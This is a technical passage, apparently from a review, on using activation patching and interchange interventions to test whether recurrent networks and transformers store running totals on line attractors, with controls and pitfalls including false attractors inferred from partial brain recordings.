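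The values along the learned direction also show where the network differs from the program. They move by about one step with each demonstration token and by one more at the trigger, as if it were another demonstration token, so the coordinate is one too high just after the trigger. They then move back by two steps at the first response and by one at each later response. The IIA doesn't capture this error because the swaps never occur at the trigger. The network's learned Phase coordinate, which reached an IIA of 0.847, also varies somewhat with the count during the response phase.

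### Errors that grow with the count

In a Multi-Object GRU with 128 units, Count swaps fail more often when the counts are large and when the source and target counts are far apart. The success rate falls fairly smoothly, so Grant and colleagues describe the count as a graded variable that resembles a symbol, although the task uses only whole numbers. People show similar effects of size and distance when they compare numbers.

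A count stored along a line would explain the effect of distance. Suppose a swap moves the state only 95% of the required distance. Raising the count by 4 leaves an error of 0.2, which probably does not change the number of responses. Raising it by 12 leaves an error of 0.6, which may well lead to one response too few. If the network instead used an unrelated activity pattern for each number, replacing 3 with 15 should be no harder than replacing 3 with 4.

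Swaps to larger counts may also fail more often because they need more correct predictions. If each prediction failed independently 1% of the time, 92% of swaps to a count of 7 would succeed, but only 81% of swaps to 20. Another possible reason is that large counts are rare in the data used to fit the map. Under the study's sampling, about 61% of the states have a count of 5 or less and 5% have a count of 15 or more, so only about 25 of the 10,000 training swaps would have counts of 15 or more in both runs. Grant and colleagues mention this imbalance, and a similar one in the training of the networks themselves, but do not test whether it explains the errors.

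The effects of size and distance also overlap, since two counts can differ by 15 only if one of them is at least 15. A more direct test of a graded variable would use values between whole numbers, but the study reports no such edits. If the variable is graded, moving the position gradually from 7 to 8 should gradually weaken the network's preference for the end token after the seventh response.

### Does the count lie on a line attractor?

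In a plot of one Multi-Object GRU, the state moves along a line as the count rises. At the trigger it jumps sideways, then returns along a parallel line as the count falls. The two lines look much like those in Mante and colleagues' decision network, which has one for each context.

The swaps show that close to one dimension is enough to carry the count. A linear map with a single dimension reaches an IIA of 0.944 for Count in the Multi-Object GRUs, almost the same as the orthogonal map with at least 16 dimensions. It reaches 0.924 in the Multi-Object LSTMs. The Same-Object networks score lower, at 0.680 for the GRUs and 0.864 for the LSTMs.

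However, a line in a plot and a one-dimensional swap do not establish a line attractor. Grant and colleagues did not search for fixed points or compute a Jacobian. They also had no need to run the networks without input, because the task supplies a token at every step.

The distinction matters because the program only specifies what happens between one token and the next. When a response token arrives, the position $s$ must change to $s - 1$. Two runs with counts of 7 and 3 then remain four apart, so the rate at which the next position changes with the present one is

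$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}} \approx 1$$

with a response token as input. This is the eigenvalue near 1 that an integrator needs. But the state is not at rest, since each response moves it to the next position.

The eigenvalue could be very different without input. The memory cell of an LSTM changes according to

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

where the forget gate $f_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input, and $i_t g_t$ is the amount added. Suppose $f_t$ is close to 1 for every token in the task but 0.5 for zero input. The network would then count correctly and pass every swap test, yet a stored count of 12 would fall to 6, 3 and 1.5 in three steps without input. It would have a working total but no line attractor.

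The task could be extended to test this. Grant and colleagues trained some of their transformers on sequences whose demonstration phase included a "void" token, which leaves the count unchanged. A recurrent network trained on these sequences would have to hold its count while void tokens arrived. One could then search for fixed points with the void token as a constant input and compare the slow eigenvectors with the learned one-dimensional map. If the count were a coordinate along a line attractor, the map's reading direction should match the left eigenvector and its writing direction should match the right eigenvector.

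### Counting down without any input

In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained five ungated networks with 128 units to read eight symbols and an instruction to repeat them two, three or four times. The networks then received zero input while they produced the copies and an end token, and the count changed without any input to drive it. The state had to keep changing because a network at rest would never reach the end token.

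States with the same number of output steps left were nearly the same whatever the original instruction. On average, they were 0.165 times as far from each other as states one copy apart. This is close to what we would expect from an integrator for histories with equal totals. However, when Dräger trained five networks on one to six copies, four learned the task, and two of those kept considerable information about the original instruction at high counts.

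At the boundary between two copies, the intervention used a fitted rule to shift the hidden state to where it should be with one copy fewer left. In 94.4% of sequences not used for fitting, the network then finished one copy early and got every symbol right. Adding only an average shift worked in 72.8%. The fitted rule can change the whole hidden state, so it does not isolate the count. Because all sequences had eight symbols, the experiment also can't distinguish a count of copies from a count of output steps.

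Dräger obtained a more graded result in linear state-space models, which update their state with a fixed matrix and no non-linearity. The matrix in these models consists of 64 separate two-dimensional rotations, each with its own scaling. Starting from a run that would produce three copies, Dräger added a multiple of one direction, $\xi$, at the first output step:

$$h' = h + (r - 3)\,\xi.$$

Here $r$ is the desired number of copies. The fit of $\xi$ used the targets 1, 2 and 5. On new sequences, the edit gave the complete correct output for 1, 2, 4 or 5 copies in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. It worked every time for 4 copies, a target the fit had not used, but failed for 6. Edits of the same length in random directions almost never worked.

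The count changes in proportion to the size of the edit, as it would if the edit patched a position on a line attractor. But the added vector turns in every rotation plane at each step instead of staying on a line, and its contributions to the end token's score largely cancel until the network is due to stop. Editing a single number can therefore control a running total well at one moment even if that number is not a position on a line attractor.

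### Earlier evidence for LSTM counters

Earlier researchers expected LSTMs to count well because of their memory cell. If the forget gate is 1 and each token adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the cell is an exact counter with no upper limit. A GRU instead takes a weighted average of its old state and a new value between $-1$ and 1, so its state stays within those bounds. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) showed that, with finite precision, an LSTM can count without limit but a GRU can't. In the paper's experiments, only the trained LSTM used particular dimensions as counters.

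In *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023) theoretically analyzed recurrent networks that close brackets, a task that also requires a count. According to Grant and colleagues, both studies found activity that grows with the count. The swaps add evidence that the network uses this activity.

The GRUs' success at counting to 20 is consistent with the theoretical limit, because 20 values can fit into a bounded range. None of the swaps requires a count above 20, so they support an integrator with a limited range. They don't show whether the LSTMs would follow a patched count of 50.

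### Transformers that count afresh

A transformer can solve the same task without carrying a count from one step to the next, because it can look back at all earlier tokens. Grant and colleagues tested this in two-layer transformers by replacing the entire state after the first layer at the most recent token. In 96.4% of trials, the network continued as it would have without the replacement. DAS swaps of Count succeeded only 11% to 13% of the time, not much more than the 8% expected from swaps with no effect.

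These transformers seem to give each token a value, $+1$ for a demonstration and $-1$ for a response, and add all the values again at every step. Swapping the value of a single token had the predicted effect in 80% of trials. Some of the failures may come from networks that use a token's position in the sequence instead of the count. Void tokens break the link between position and count, and in transformers trained with them, swaps had the predicted effect in 93.5% of trials. In a simpler transformer with one layer, adding a token's contribution to the sum changed the stopping point as predicted in every case.

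Grant and colleagues also prove that this approach is unavoidable in a shallow transformer. Information can move between token positions only through an attention layer. If each position's total depends on the previous position's total, every update needs at least one layer, and updating the total through 20 tokens takes at least 20 layers. The proof rules out only totals updated step by step. A transformer can still compute a total at each position from all the tokens at once, and that total may be easy to decode even if the next step does not use it.

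In larger language models, too, a count can be decodable but have little effect on the answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a linear readout recovers the running count at every depth tested, but setting the count to a different value at the last token of the prompt leaves the answer unchanged almost everywhere. Shifting the count at every item, from the middle layers onward, changes the answer in three of six models, but only by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift.

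### Count directions and other tracked states

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited a count that the model needs to process later inputs. Their four-layer transformers read sequences of the symbols $a$, $b$ and their inverses. The running count $X$ is the number of $a$'s minus the number of inverse $a$'s. Each $b$ adds the current $X$ to a second total, $Z$, and each inverse $b$ subtracts it.

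A linear readout recovered $X$ with an $R^2$ of at least 0.994 at most positions. Zhang and Li then found the direction in which the first layer's activity changes with $X$ and shifted the activity along it. Shifting towards higher $X$ raised the predicted $Z$ at a $b$ and lowered it at an inverse $b$, as the rule requires. Edits at two positions had roughly additive effects on $Z$, departing from additivity by at most 0.30.

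However, the edit did not simply change the count. In a separate test, an edit meant to raise $X$ by 2 raised the model's own prediction of $X$ by 0.18 in one network and by about 0.001 in the other two. In an integrator, the prediction would have risen by the full 2. Zhang and Li therefore say they have not isolated the count.

Zhang and Li's swaps in GRUs and LSTMs worked much better, but these networks tracked rearrangements of five objects instead of a count. At an intermediate stage of training, they tracked the locations of only two of the objects, which gives 20 possible pairs of locations. Zhang and Li found a subspace that carried this information, with three dimensions in four networks and seven in two others. After they replaced its contents with those from another run, the predictions followed the copied locations, updated by the target run's own inputs, in 90.0% to 99.9% of cases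 over the next 50 steps.

A position patch should persist and update in this way. But in the networks with a three-dimensional subspace, the average states for the 20 possibilities lie close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each input approximately rotates them. A successful swap in a few dimensions can therefore transfer either one of several separate states or a position along a line. For the counting networks, the evidence for a graded total includes the line-like plots, the one-dimensional swaps and the pattern of errors, as well as the high IIA.

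## Ways a patching result can mislead

The swaps in counting networks are good evidence that a network uses a running total. But a patch can fail even when the network stores the value, or succeed through a pathway the network never uses on its own. Researchers have found examples of both, mostly outside line attractors, and these show which controls a position patch needs.

### Values stored by magnitude

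In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. The network reads the whole sequence before repeating it, so its hidden state then has to contain every symbol and its position. During repetition, each symbol the network produces becomes its next input. The smallest networks, with 48 units, repeated 95% of new sequences without an error, and networks with 128 or more units repeated practically all of them.

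Csordás and colleagues first expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. To test this, they used a version of DAS that learns both a rotation and which rotated coordinates belong to each position. They replaced the coordinates for some positions with those from another sequence, and counted the intervention as successful only if the network then produced the correct mixture of the two sequences. They also looked for subspaces that each hold a pair of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the share of successful interventions for both approaches and for a third, which changes a symbol by its magnitude.

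| Units | Linear swap, single symbols | Linear swap, pairs | Magnitude edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Both linear swaps fail almost completely in the two smallest sizes, although these networks clearly remember the sequences. The 64-unit networks gradually close all their update gates, which control how much of each input enters the state. A symbol therefore points in the same direction wherever it occurs, and its size indicates its position. Csordás and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model whose state after three symbols is

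$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.16\,x_3.$$

The first symbol dominates the sum, so the readout can identify it. The network then receives this symbol as input and subtracts it, leaving the second symbol dominant. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion representation" because the network has to remove one layer to reach the next.

Decimal numbers work in a similar way. The three digits of 0.472 share a single quantity at different scales, and no linear function of that quantity returns the middle digit alone. One can still change the middle digit from 7 to 3 by subtracting 0.04. The magnitude edit does the same for a symbol at position $j$:

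$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b.$$

Here $e$ is a learned vector for each symbol, $s_j$ is the learned scale for each unit at position $j$, and $\odot$ is unit-by-unit multiplication. When Csordás and colleagues fixed both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the exponential decay, accuracy fell to 21%.

The linear method can find subspaces in a 64-unit network when they exist, so having only 64 dimensions doesn't explain why the linear swaps failed. Csordás and colleagues tested this with GRUs of the same size that didn't receive their own output as input. In these networks, linear swaps of pairs succeeded 95% of the time, and the magnitude edit only 41%.

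Some decoders would have missed the stored sequence too. In the original 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered the complete sequence in 1% of cases and a small non-linear network in 4%. A probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered it in 97%.

The magnitude edit also works in the largest networks, where linear swaps show that each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates in these networks also close in order, so a gradual scale can approximate them well enough. So two different descriptions of the code can both pass an intervention test on the same network.

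A running total on a line attractor is a magnitude along a direction, and a linear patch can easily change it. The result can mislead when several quantities share that direction. Suppose a network tracked two whole-number counts, $A$ and $B$, both below 100, at the position $A + 0.01B$. A position patch would copy both counts, and no linear patch could copy $A$ alone. Failure to copy $A$ alone would show only that $A$ has no linear coordinate of its own. Csordás and colleagues found magnitude codes only in small GRUs, on a task that reads the memory in a fixed order, so it is unclear how often counters or classifiers use them.

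### Patched states that the network never reaches

A patch combines parts of two natural states, and the result may not be a natural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* illustrates this with a class whose states fill a disc of radius $r$. With the origin at the disc's centre, let the source be $(r, 0)$ and the target $(0, r)$. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the target gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre.

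The paper proves more generally that coordinate patches always stay within the set of natural states only if that set contains every combination of the coordinates' values. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

A position patch can create a state that the network never reaches in a normal run, unless every position on the line occurs with every off-line component. This condition may not hold even if the line is perfectly straight. In the Yelp GRU, for example, the initial state adds emphasis to the first words of a review. Patching a very large sentiment total into a run after its second word would combine that emphasis with a total that no review can reach in two words.

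In practice, patches also produce unusual states. The paper compared natural activity in language models with activity edited by three methods: adding the difference between two average activations, reconstructing activity from a sparse autoencoder's learned features, and DAS. It used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that the points of one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural activity was larger than the distance between natural samples. This does not invalidate the methods, because some departures from natural activity are harmless.

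A departure $v$ is harmless to the next layer if the layer's weights $W$ map it to zero, so that $W(h + v) = Wh$. In a recurrent network, it must also have no effect at later steps. The second unit in the two-unit example has no immediate effect on the output, but it changes where the state settles.

The paper calls other departures pernicious because they produce the expected answer through a hidden pathway. In its constructed circuit, three rectified linear units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural class A states activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. The patch adds the average difference between classes A and B to two class B states. Both are then classified as A, but one of them only because the patch activates the third unit. In that case, the patch produces the expected classification but doesn't show how the network normally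 recognises class A.

A hidden pathway may also have no effect until a particular context arrives. In an extended version of the circuit, a context signal of 0.9 changes the patched state's answer from A to a third class, C, although no natural state would produce C with that signal. A recurrent network receives a new context with every input, so a patched total could persist correctly through ten neutral words and then cause an error at the eleventh.

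### Keeping patched states close to natural ones

One remedy is to include naturalness in the training of the patch. For each swap, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* collects natural states that have the variable values the patched state should have, and averages them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. A "counterfactual latent" loss then penalises the difference:

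$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\lVert h' - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(h', h_{\text{CL}}).$$

Adding a small amount of this loss to DAS in a 7-billion-parameter language model reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. Another version of the loss applies only to the subspaces of the causal variables. When used without the usual DAS loss on artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the earth mover's distance along the two relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. Its IIA was 0.999, compared with 0.997, in a test that included held-out classes.

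This version also transferred better between a group of closely spaced classes and a group of widely spaced ones. Across 30 alignments, IIA on the other group was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the distance. The alignments came from three training objectives, so the objective may explain part of this relation. According to the paper, a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but can't rule them out.

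A line attractor makes it easy to find natural states to compare with a patched state. If a patch is meant to set the total to 5 in a run that has just read "not", one can construct a text that brings the total to 5 without patching, then add "not". The patched state should be close to the state after this text, and the network should respond to later input in the same way from either state.

### The subspace illusion

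Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that DAS can find a subspace that controls the output without containing the variable the network uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes this illusion as a combination of activity that does not affect the output and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but does not vary across natural inputs.

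Three units are enough to show how this works for a continuous variable. Let the hidden state and output for a value $s$ be

$$h = (s,\, 0,\, s), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first unit tracks $s$ but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, and the third determines the answer. Now make a one-direction swap along $u = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a source with value $s'$. This gives

$$h' = \left(\frac{s + s'}{2},\; \frac{s' - s}{2},\; s\right), \qquad y' = (s' - s) + s = s'.$$

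The output equals the source's value for every pair of runs. A plot of observed against predicted changes would have a slope of exactly 1, so a graded score would not reveal the problem either. But the third unit, which normally carries the value to the output, still holds $s$. Swapping only the first or only the second unit would have no effect, because the output ignores the first unit, and the second unit is 0 in both runs.

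Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The two groups disagree partly about what a patch should establish. In the three-unit network, the swap correctly predicts the output after an edit but gives the wrong location for the value in an unedited run.

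In a recurrent network, how long a patch's effect lasts can help distinguish these claims. Suppose the third unit keeps its value from step to step, while activity in the second halves at each step and does not feed the third. The illusory patch would then lose 97% of its effect in five steps, whereas a patch of the third unit would keep all of its effect. If the second unit did feed the third, the illusory patch could change the stored total permanently, but through a route that is never used in natural runs. The result would then be evidence that the total matters, but it would still give the wrong location for the total. Comparing the patched states with natural ones would reveal the problem in both cases, because the second unit is never active without a patch.

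### Straight patches on a curved line

The fixed points in a trained network often lie along a curve. Suppose they form an arc of radius 1, with the angle $\theta$ as the line coordinate, and the network returns any displaced state to the arc along a radius. The target rests at $\theta = 0$, the point $(1, 0)$, where the local direction of the line is $(0, 1)$. A position patch meant to increase the angle by $\Delta$ moves the state in this direction to $(1, \Delta)$, and the state then settles at $\arctan \Delta$ instead of $\Delta$.

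| Intended angle | Distance from the arc after the patch | Angle after settling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Small patches work, but after large ones the network settles at a total below the intended one. An experimenter might conclude that the network can't store large totals, when the error actually comes from patching in a straight line. The settled state also looks natural because it lies on the arc. In the two-unit example, the error came from using the wrong reading vector. Here the reading vector is correct at the starting point, but the line attractor bends away from the patch.

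Placing the state directly on the arc at the intended angle removes this error but leaves open what to do with the off-line component. Suppose the target is at $(1.3, 0)$, displaced outwards by 0.3. If we move its position to an angle of 1 and keep the displacement at $(0.3, 0)$, the state settles at an angle of 0.79. If we rotate the displacement with the curve, the state settles at 1. A position patch on a curve therefore has to specify how the off-line component changes direction along the line.

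Experiments on language models show that the choice between a straight and a curved path can matter. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the model's activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve, and recorded the output probabilities.

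Probability moved from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight path. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's normal output distributions and added up the outputs' distances from it at every step.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
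| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path does better than the straight path by an average factor of 2.8, but some of that advantage may come from how much of the original activation each method preserved. The straight method replaced the whole activation vector at the edited position, while the curved method replaced only 64 principal components and kept the rest.

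Both paths also start and end at the same averages, so they differ only in the values between. A patch that moves one resting state all the way to another would land in the right place by either path. The straight method causes problems when a patch interpolates to an intermediate value or extends a local direction too far.

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the output distribution change in its natural order, without requiring the activations to follow the fitted curve. For weekdays, the resulting paths had an $R^2$ of 0.77 with the curved path, compared with 0.42 for a straight one. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24. These results make it less likely that the curve is merely a product of the fitting procedure.

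An edit along a straight line can change the intended quantity correctly but also alter another one. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama-3.2-1B as it reads numbers drawn from a normal distribution and predicts the next one. The model's predictions come to match the distribution's mean and spread. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 could produce a mean of 500, but it also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the fitted curve kept the spread closer to the intended 100.

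However, a state can be far from the curve and still be natural. Sarfati and colleagues also changed the mean of the input numbers abruptly from 300 to 700. The model quickly adopted the new mean, but the spread of its predictions first increased and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, so the network passed through unusual predictions without any edit. In a network with a line attractor, the state just after an informative word is also naturally off the line, so one should compare a patched state with natural states at the same stage of processing.

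These experiments used transformers, in which later layers process an edited activation without repeatedly returning it to a line of resting states. Wurgaft and colleagues also used a network with a GRU, trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley, but they edited the activations of the image encoder that feeds the GRU, not the recurrent hidden state. Moving the encoder activations along a straight path produced blurred cars, followed by a jump to the final position.

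The encoder's curve folds back on itself, so states for distant car positions can be close together in the full space. Distances along the curve of outputs had a correlation of 0.06 with straight-line distances between states and 0.99 with distances along the activation curve. On a line attractor with such a fold, the fixed point nearest to a state might be far from the position where the state would settle. Running the network without input would show where it settles.

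### Maps that fit any algorithm

Straight directions can fail, but allowing the alignment map to take any invertible form makes the test nearly meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm by some non-linear map. These assumptions include input-injectivity, meaning that different inputs lead to different hidden states, and output-surjectivity, meaning that the hidden states can produce every output.

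The assumptions suggest how such a map can produce a misleading result. If every input leaves a distinct hidden state, a flexible enough map can identify the input from that state and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it needs only a hidden state from which the network gives the required answer, and such a state exists if the network can produce every output. Patching can then succeed when the map computes the variables and the network supplies only distinguishable states and a readout.

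The paper's experiments show that this happens in practice. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised networks reached an IIA of over 80% on a task that compares two pairs of objects, which earlier work had used to demonstrate DAS. Randomly initialised language models reached 100% on a task that asks who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". The smallest trained models also aligned with an algorithm for this task, although they could not solve it. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect alignment, so the complexity of the map can still be informative when a perfect score is not.

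The general result does not hold if the maps must be linear, but linear maps would have missed the memory in Csordás and colleagues' small GRUs. The paper that proves the general result calls this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma and finds no principled way to resolve it. Linear maps can also mislead, since they fitted two different programs in the counting networks.

A non-linear map can still be informative if it is constrained enough that it can fail. The magnitude edit uses one vector per symbol and a simple formula for the scale, and Csordás and colleagues tested it on sequences that did not occur in training. It usually succeeded in 64-unit GRUs with feedback and usually failed in those without it. A map that could imitate any algorithm would be expected to succeed without feedback too.

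As another restriction, Wurgaft and colleagues propose fitting the curve to natural activations before making any interventions, so that its shape can't be fitted to the answers the swaps are supposed to produce. A position patch can be restricted further because the fixed points and the Jacobian's eigenvectors come from the network's dynamics. If these determine the patch completely, no part of it is chosen according to whether swaps succeed. Choosing a scale factor, a number of slow modes or a place to patch by looking at the results would bring back some freedom to fit the patch to the expected answers.

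Testing a fitted map on new inputs is useful because a map that memorised its training examples would fail. But a flexible map might learn to calculate the total from the inputs and still pass, so it is also useful to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If it reaches a similar IIA there, the trained network's score is not evidence that training produced an integrator.

### Controls for a line attractor test

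After a position patch, the state should return to the line at the intended position. To check this, one can run a copy of the network from the patched state without input and compare the position where it settles to the source's position on the line. On a slow manifold, the run should be long enough for off-line activity to decay but short enough to limit drift along the line. If off-line activity has a time constant of 10 steps and the position has one of 1,000, then after 50 steps less than 1% of the off-line activity remains, and the position has lost about 5%. Letting the source settle for the same number of steps makes the comparison fairer, because both positions then drift for the same time. Measuring the distance from natural states immediately after the patch is also useful, since a state can return to the line after passing through a hidden pathway.

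The output should be read at several delays after the patch. A dormant direction can look like the stored value if the output is read only immediately, and activity that feeds the line can look like the line itself if the output is read only late. Some runs should continue with only neutral inputs, to test whether the patched value lasts. Others should continue with varied informative inputs, to test whether the network adds to the new value normally and whether an unusual context triggers an error. Each patched run also needs an unpatched run with the same inputs for comparison.

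Random directions of equal size test whether any disturbance of that length would change the output. In a network with 256 units, though, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.06 with the readout weights. Almost any direction that points roughly along the readout would beat it, whether or not the network stores a total there. A harder control is a displacement $d$ of the same length as the patch that satisfies

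$$w^\top d = w^\top r_1\,(s' - s), \qquad \ell_1^\top d = 0.$$

In the linear approximation, the displacement $d$ immediately changes the output by as much as the patch does, without changing the line coordinate. Its effect should fade while the patch's effect persists. Such a displacement may not exist, for example if $w$ and $\ell_1$ are parallel. In that case, one can exchange the off-line components of two runs with equal totals, which at least uses displacements of a natural size and direction. In a simple integrator, this exchange should have no lasting effect.

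Finally, the patch needs to be tested on values that were not used to fit it. If a curve or scale factor were fitted on totals from $-5$ to $5$, leaving out 2 and 3, the omitted totals would test interpolation and totals such as 8 would test extrapolation. Both tests are needed, since Dräger's edit of a copy count passed the interpolation test but not the extrapolation test. Some combinations of total and context also need to be held out, because a patch may install a total of 5 in a neutral context but fail to install it just after "not".

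## Line attractors inferred from brain recordings

Neuroscientists also train recurrent networks to reproduce recorded neural activity. They then search the fitted networks for fixed points and slow modes, and attribute what they find to the recorded brain area. Researchers have used this method to propose that line attractors in the brain accumulate rewards and internal drives such as aggression.

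Patching the position in such a fitted network could have exactly the effect expected of an integrator even if the brain works differently. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network fitted to activity from only part of a circuit can have a line attractor when the circuit has none.

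### Two circuits that integrate

Qian and colleagues compare two circuits that obey the same equation,

$$\tau\,\frac{dz}{dt} = -z + Jz + b\,u,$$

where $z$ is the activity, $u$ the signal to integrate, $b$ the input weights and $\tau$ the time a single unit takes to lose most of its activity. A mode of $J$ with a real eigenvalue $\lambda$ below 1 has the time constant $\tau/(1-\lambda)$. An eigenvalue of 1 exactly cancels the loss $-z$.

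In the classic line attractor, each of $D$ units connects to all the others with weight $1/(D-1)$. When all units are equally active, each receives as much as it loses, so the activity stays constant.

In a feedforward chain, each unit excites only the next one. With $J_{ij} = 1$ if $j = i+1$ and 0 otherwise, signals travel from unit $D$ down to unit 1. All eigenvalues of $J$ are zero, so there is no slow mode, but a signal still takes about $D\tau$ to pass through the chain. The chain tolerates small errors in its weights much better than the line attractor. It can also be hard to see in a recording, because each stage may be a pattern of activity across the whole population instead of a single neuron.

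Qian and colleagues simulated both circuits with 500 units. The line attractor had one eigenvalue of 0.999 and 499 eigenvalues of 0.2, which give time constants of $1{,}000\tau$ and $1.25\tau$. The chain had extra connections from every stage to the last, which kept its activity low-dimensional. They then fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to 5% of the units in each circuit.

Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. Qian and colleagues tested them for a line attractor with a score that Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*. The score is $\log_2(\tau_1/\tau_2)$, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the longest and second-longest time constants, and a value above 1 counts as an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest mode lasted more than 64 times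 as long as the next. Finding a line attractor is qualitatively right for the first circuit but wrong for the chain.

### How an unrecorded input becomes self-excitation

To explain the error, Qian and colleagues replaced the known signal with random noise of equal strength in every unit. The true circuit has $D$ units and weights $B$. The fitted network has only the $d$ recorded units, with weights $A$. For a long recording and negligible regularisation, the best estimate is

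$$\hat{A} = P B S P^\top \big(P S P^\top\big)^{-1},$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the circuit's activity and $P$ selects the recorded units. This is a linear regression that predicts the recurrent input to each recorded unit from the activity of all recorded units. With every unit recorded, it returns the true weights.

The smallest case, with only the last unit of a chain recorded, can be worked out by hand:

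1. Unit 1 receives its input from unit 2, which is missing from the recording.
2. The fitted network has a single weight $a$, from unit 1 to itself. The regression sets it to $\mathrm{Cov}(z_2, z_1)/\mathrm{Var}(z_1)$.
3. Write $V$ for the variance of unit 1, measured in multiples of what its own noise alone would produce. Because $V$ is constant over time, gains and losses balance, which requires $V = \mathrm{Cov}(z_2, z_1) + 1$.
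4. Therefore $a = 1 - 1/V$, and the fitted time constant is $\tau/(1-a) = V\tau$.

Every additional unit upstream contributes noise, so $V$ grows with the length of the chain.

| Units in the chain | Fitted weight $a$ | Fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5$\tau$ |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11$\tau$ |
| 500 | 0.96 | 25$\tau$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 113$\tau$ |

The derivation hardly depends on the circuit being a chain. In any stable linear circuit with this kind of noise, a single recorded unit gives $a = 1 - 1/V$, so a unit that fluctuates strongly seems to excite itself, whatever actually causes the fluctuations.

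Recording more units helps only partly. Qian and colleagues prove that when the last $d$ units of an ever longer chain are recorded, the fitted network recovers the connections among them. But it also adds a self-connection, with a weight that approaches 1, to the unit that receives the unrecorded input. One eigenvalue then approaches 1 and the others approach 0, which makes a line attractor. A small network whose units' activity decays quickly can produce slow activity only in this way.

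Partial recording distorts the inferred dynamics much less when the circuit has a real line attractor. If the circuit's weights are symmetric, the fit never overestimates the longest time constant, and it recovers the line attractor as long as the main eigenvalue is close enough to 1. We would therefore expect a line attractor in the fitted network from either circuit.

Qian and colleagues also found false attractors when they fitted networks to simulated circuits with low-rank weights, in which activity along some directions strongly drives activity along others without feedback. Like the chains, these circuits have no slow modes, but with 5% of the units recorded, the fitted network had a false line attractor for a circuit of rank 2 and a false plane attractor for one of rank 3. Networks fitted to non-linear circuits had false fixed points or cycles. Four fitting methods all got the attractor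 structure wrong, and adding hidden units to the fitted network did not solve the problem.

The usual way of choosing a model's size adds to the bias. Researchers often use the smallest number of hidden variables that explains enough of the variance, which would be at most two for either of the 500-unit integrators. Two variables can't form a long chain, so this choice practically guarantees a line attractor. A line attractor found by fitting a model is therefore a hypothesis about the circuit, and Qian and colleagues regard perturbing the neurons directly as the obvious way to test it.

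### Stimulating neurons in the hypothalamus

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Models fitted to recordings from male mice during fights had suggested an approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus. The group hypothesized that the position on the line encodes how intense an aggressive state is and how long it lasts.

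Testing this required stimulating particular neurons while recording others, which is hard to do in a fighting mouse. The experimenters therefore had mice watch other mice fight while their own heads were held still. The neurons also showed line attractor dynamics while the mice watched. The experimenters identified the neurons that contributed to the line with two-photon imaging, which measures calcium in individual cells as a sign of their activity. They then activated those neurons with holographic optogenetics, which directs light at chosen cells that have been made light-sensitive.

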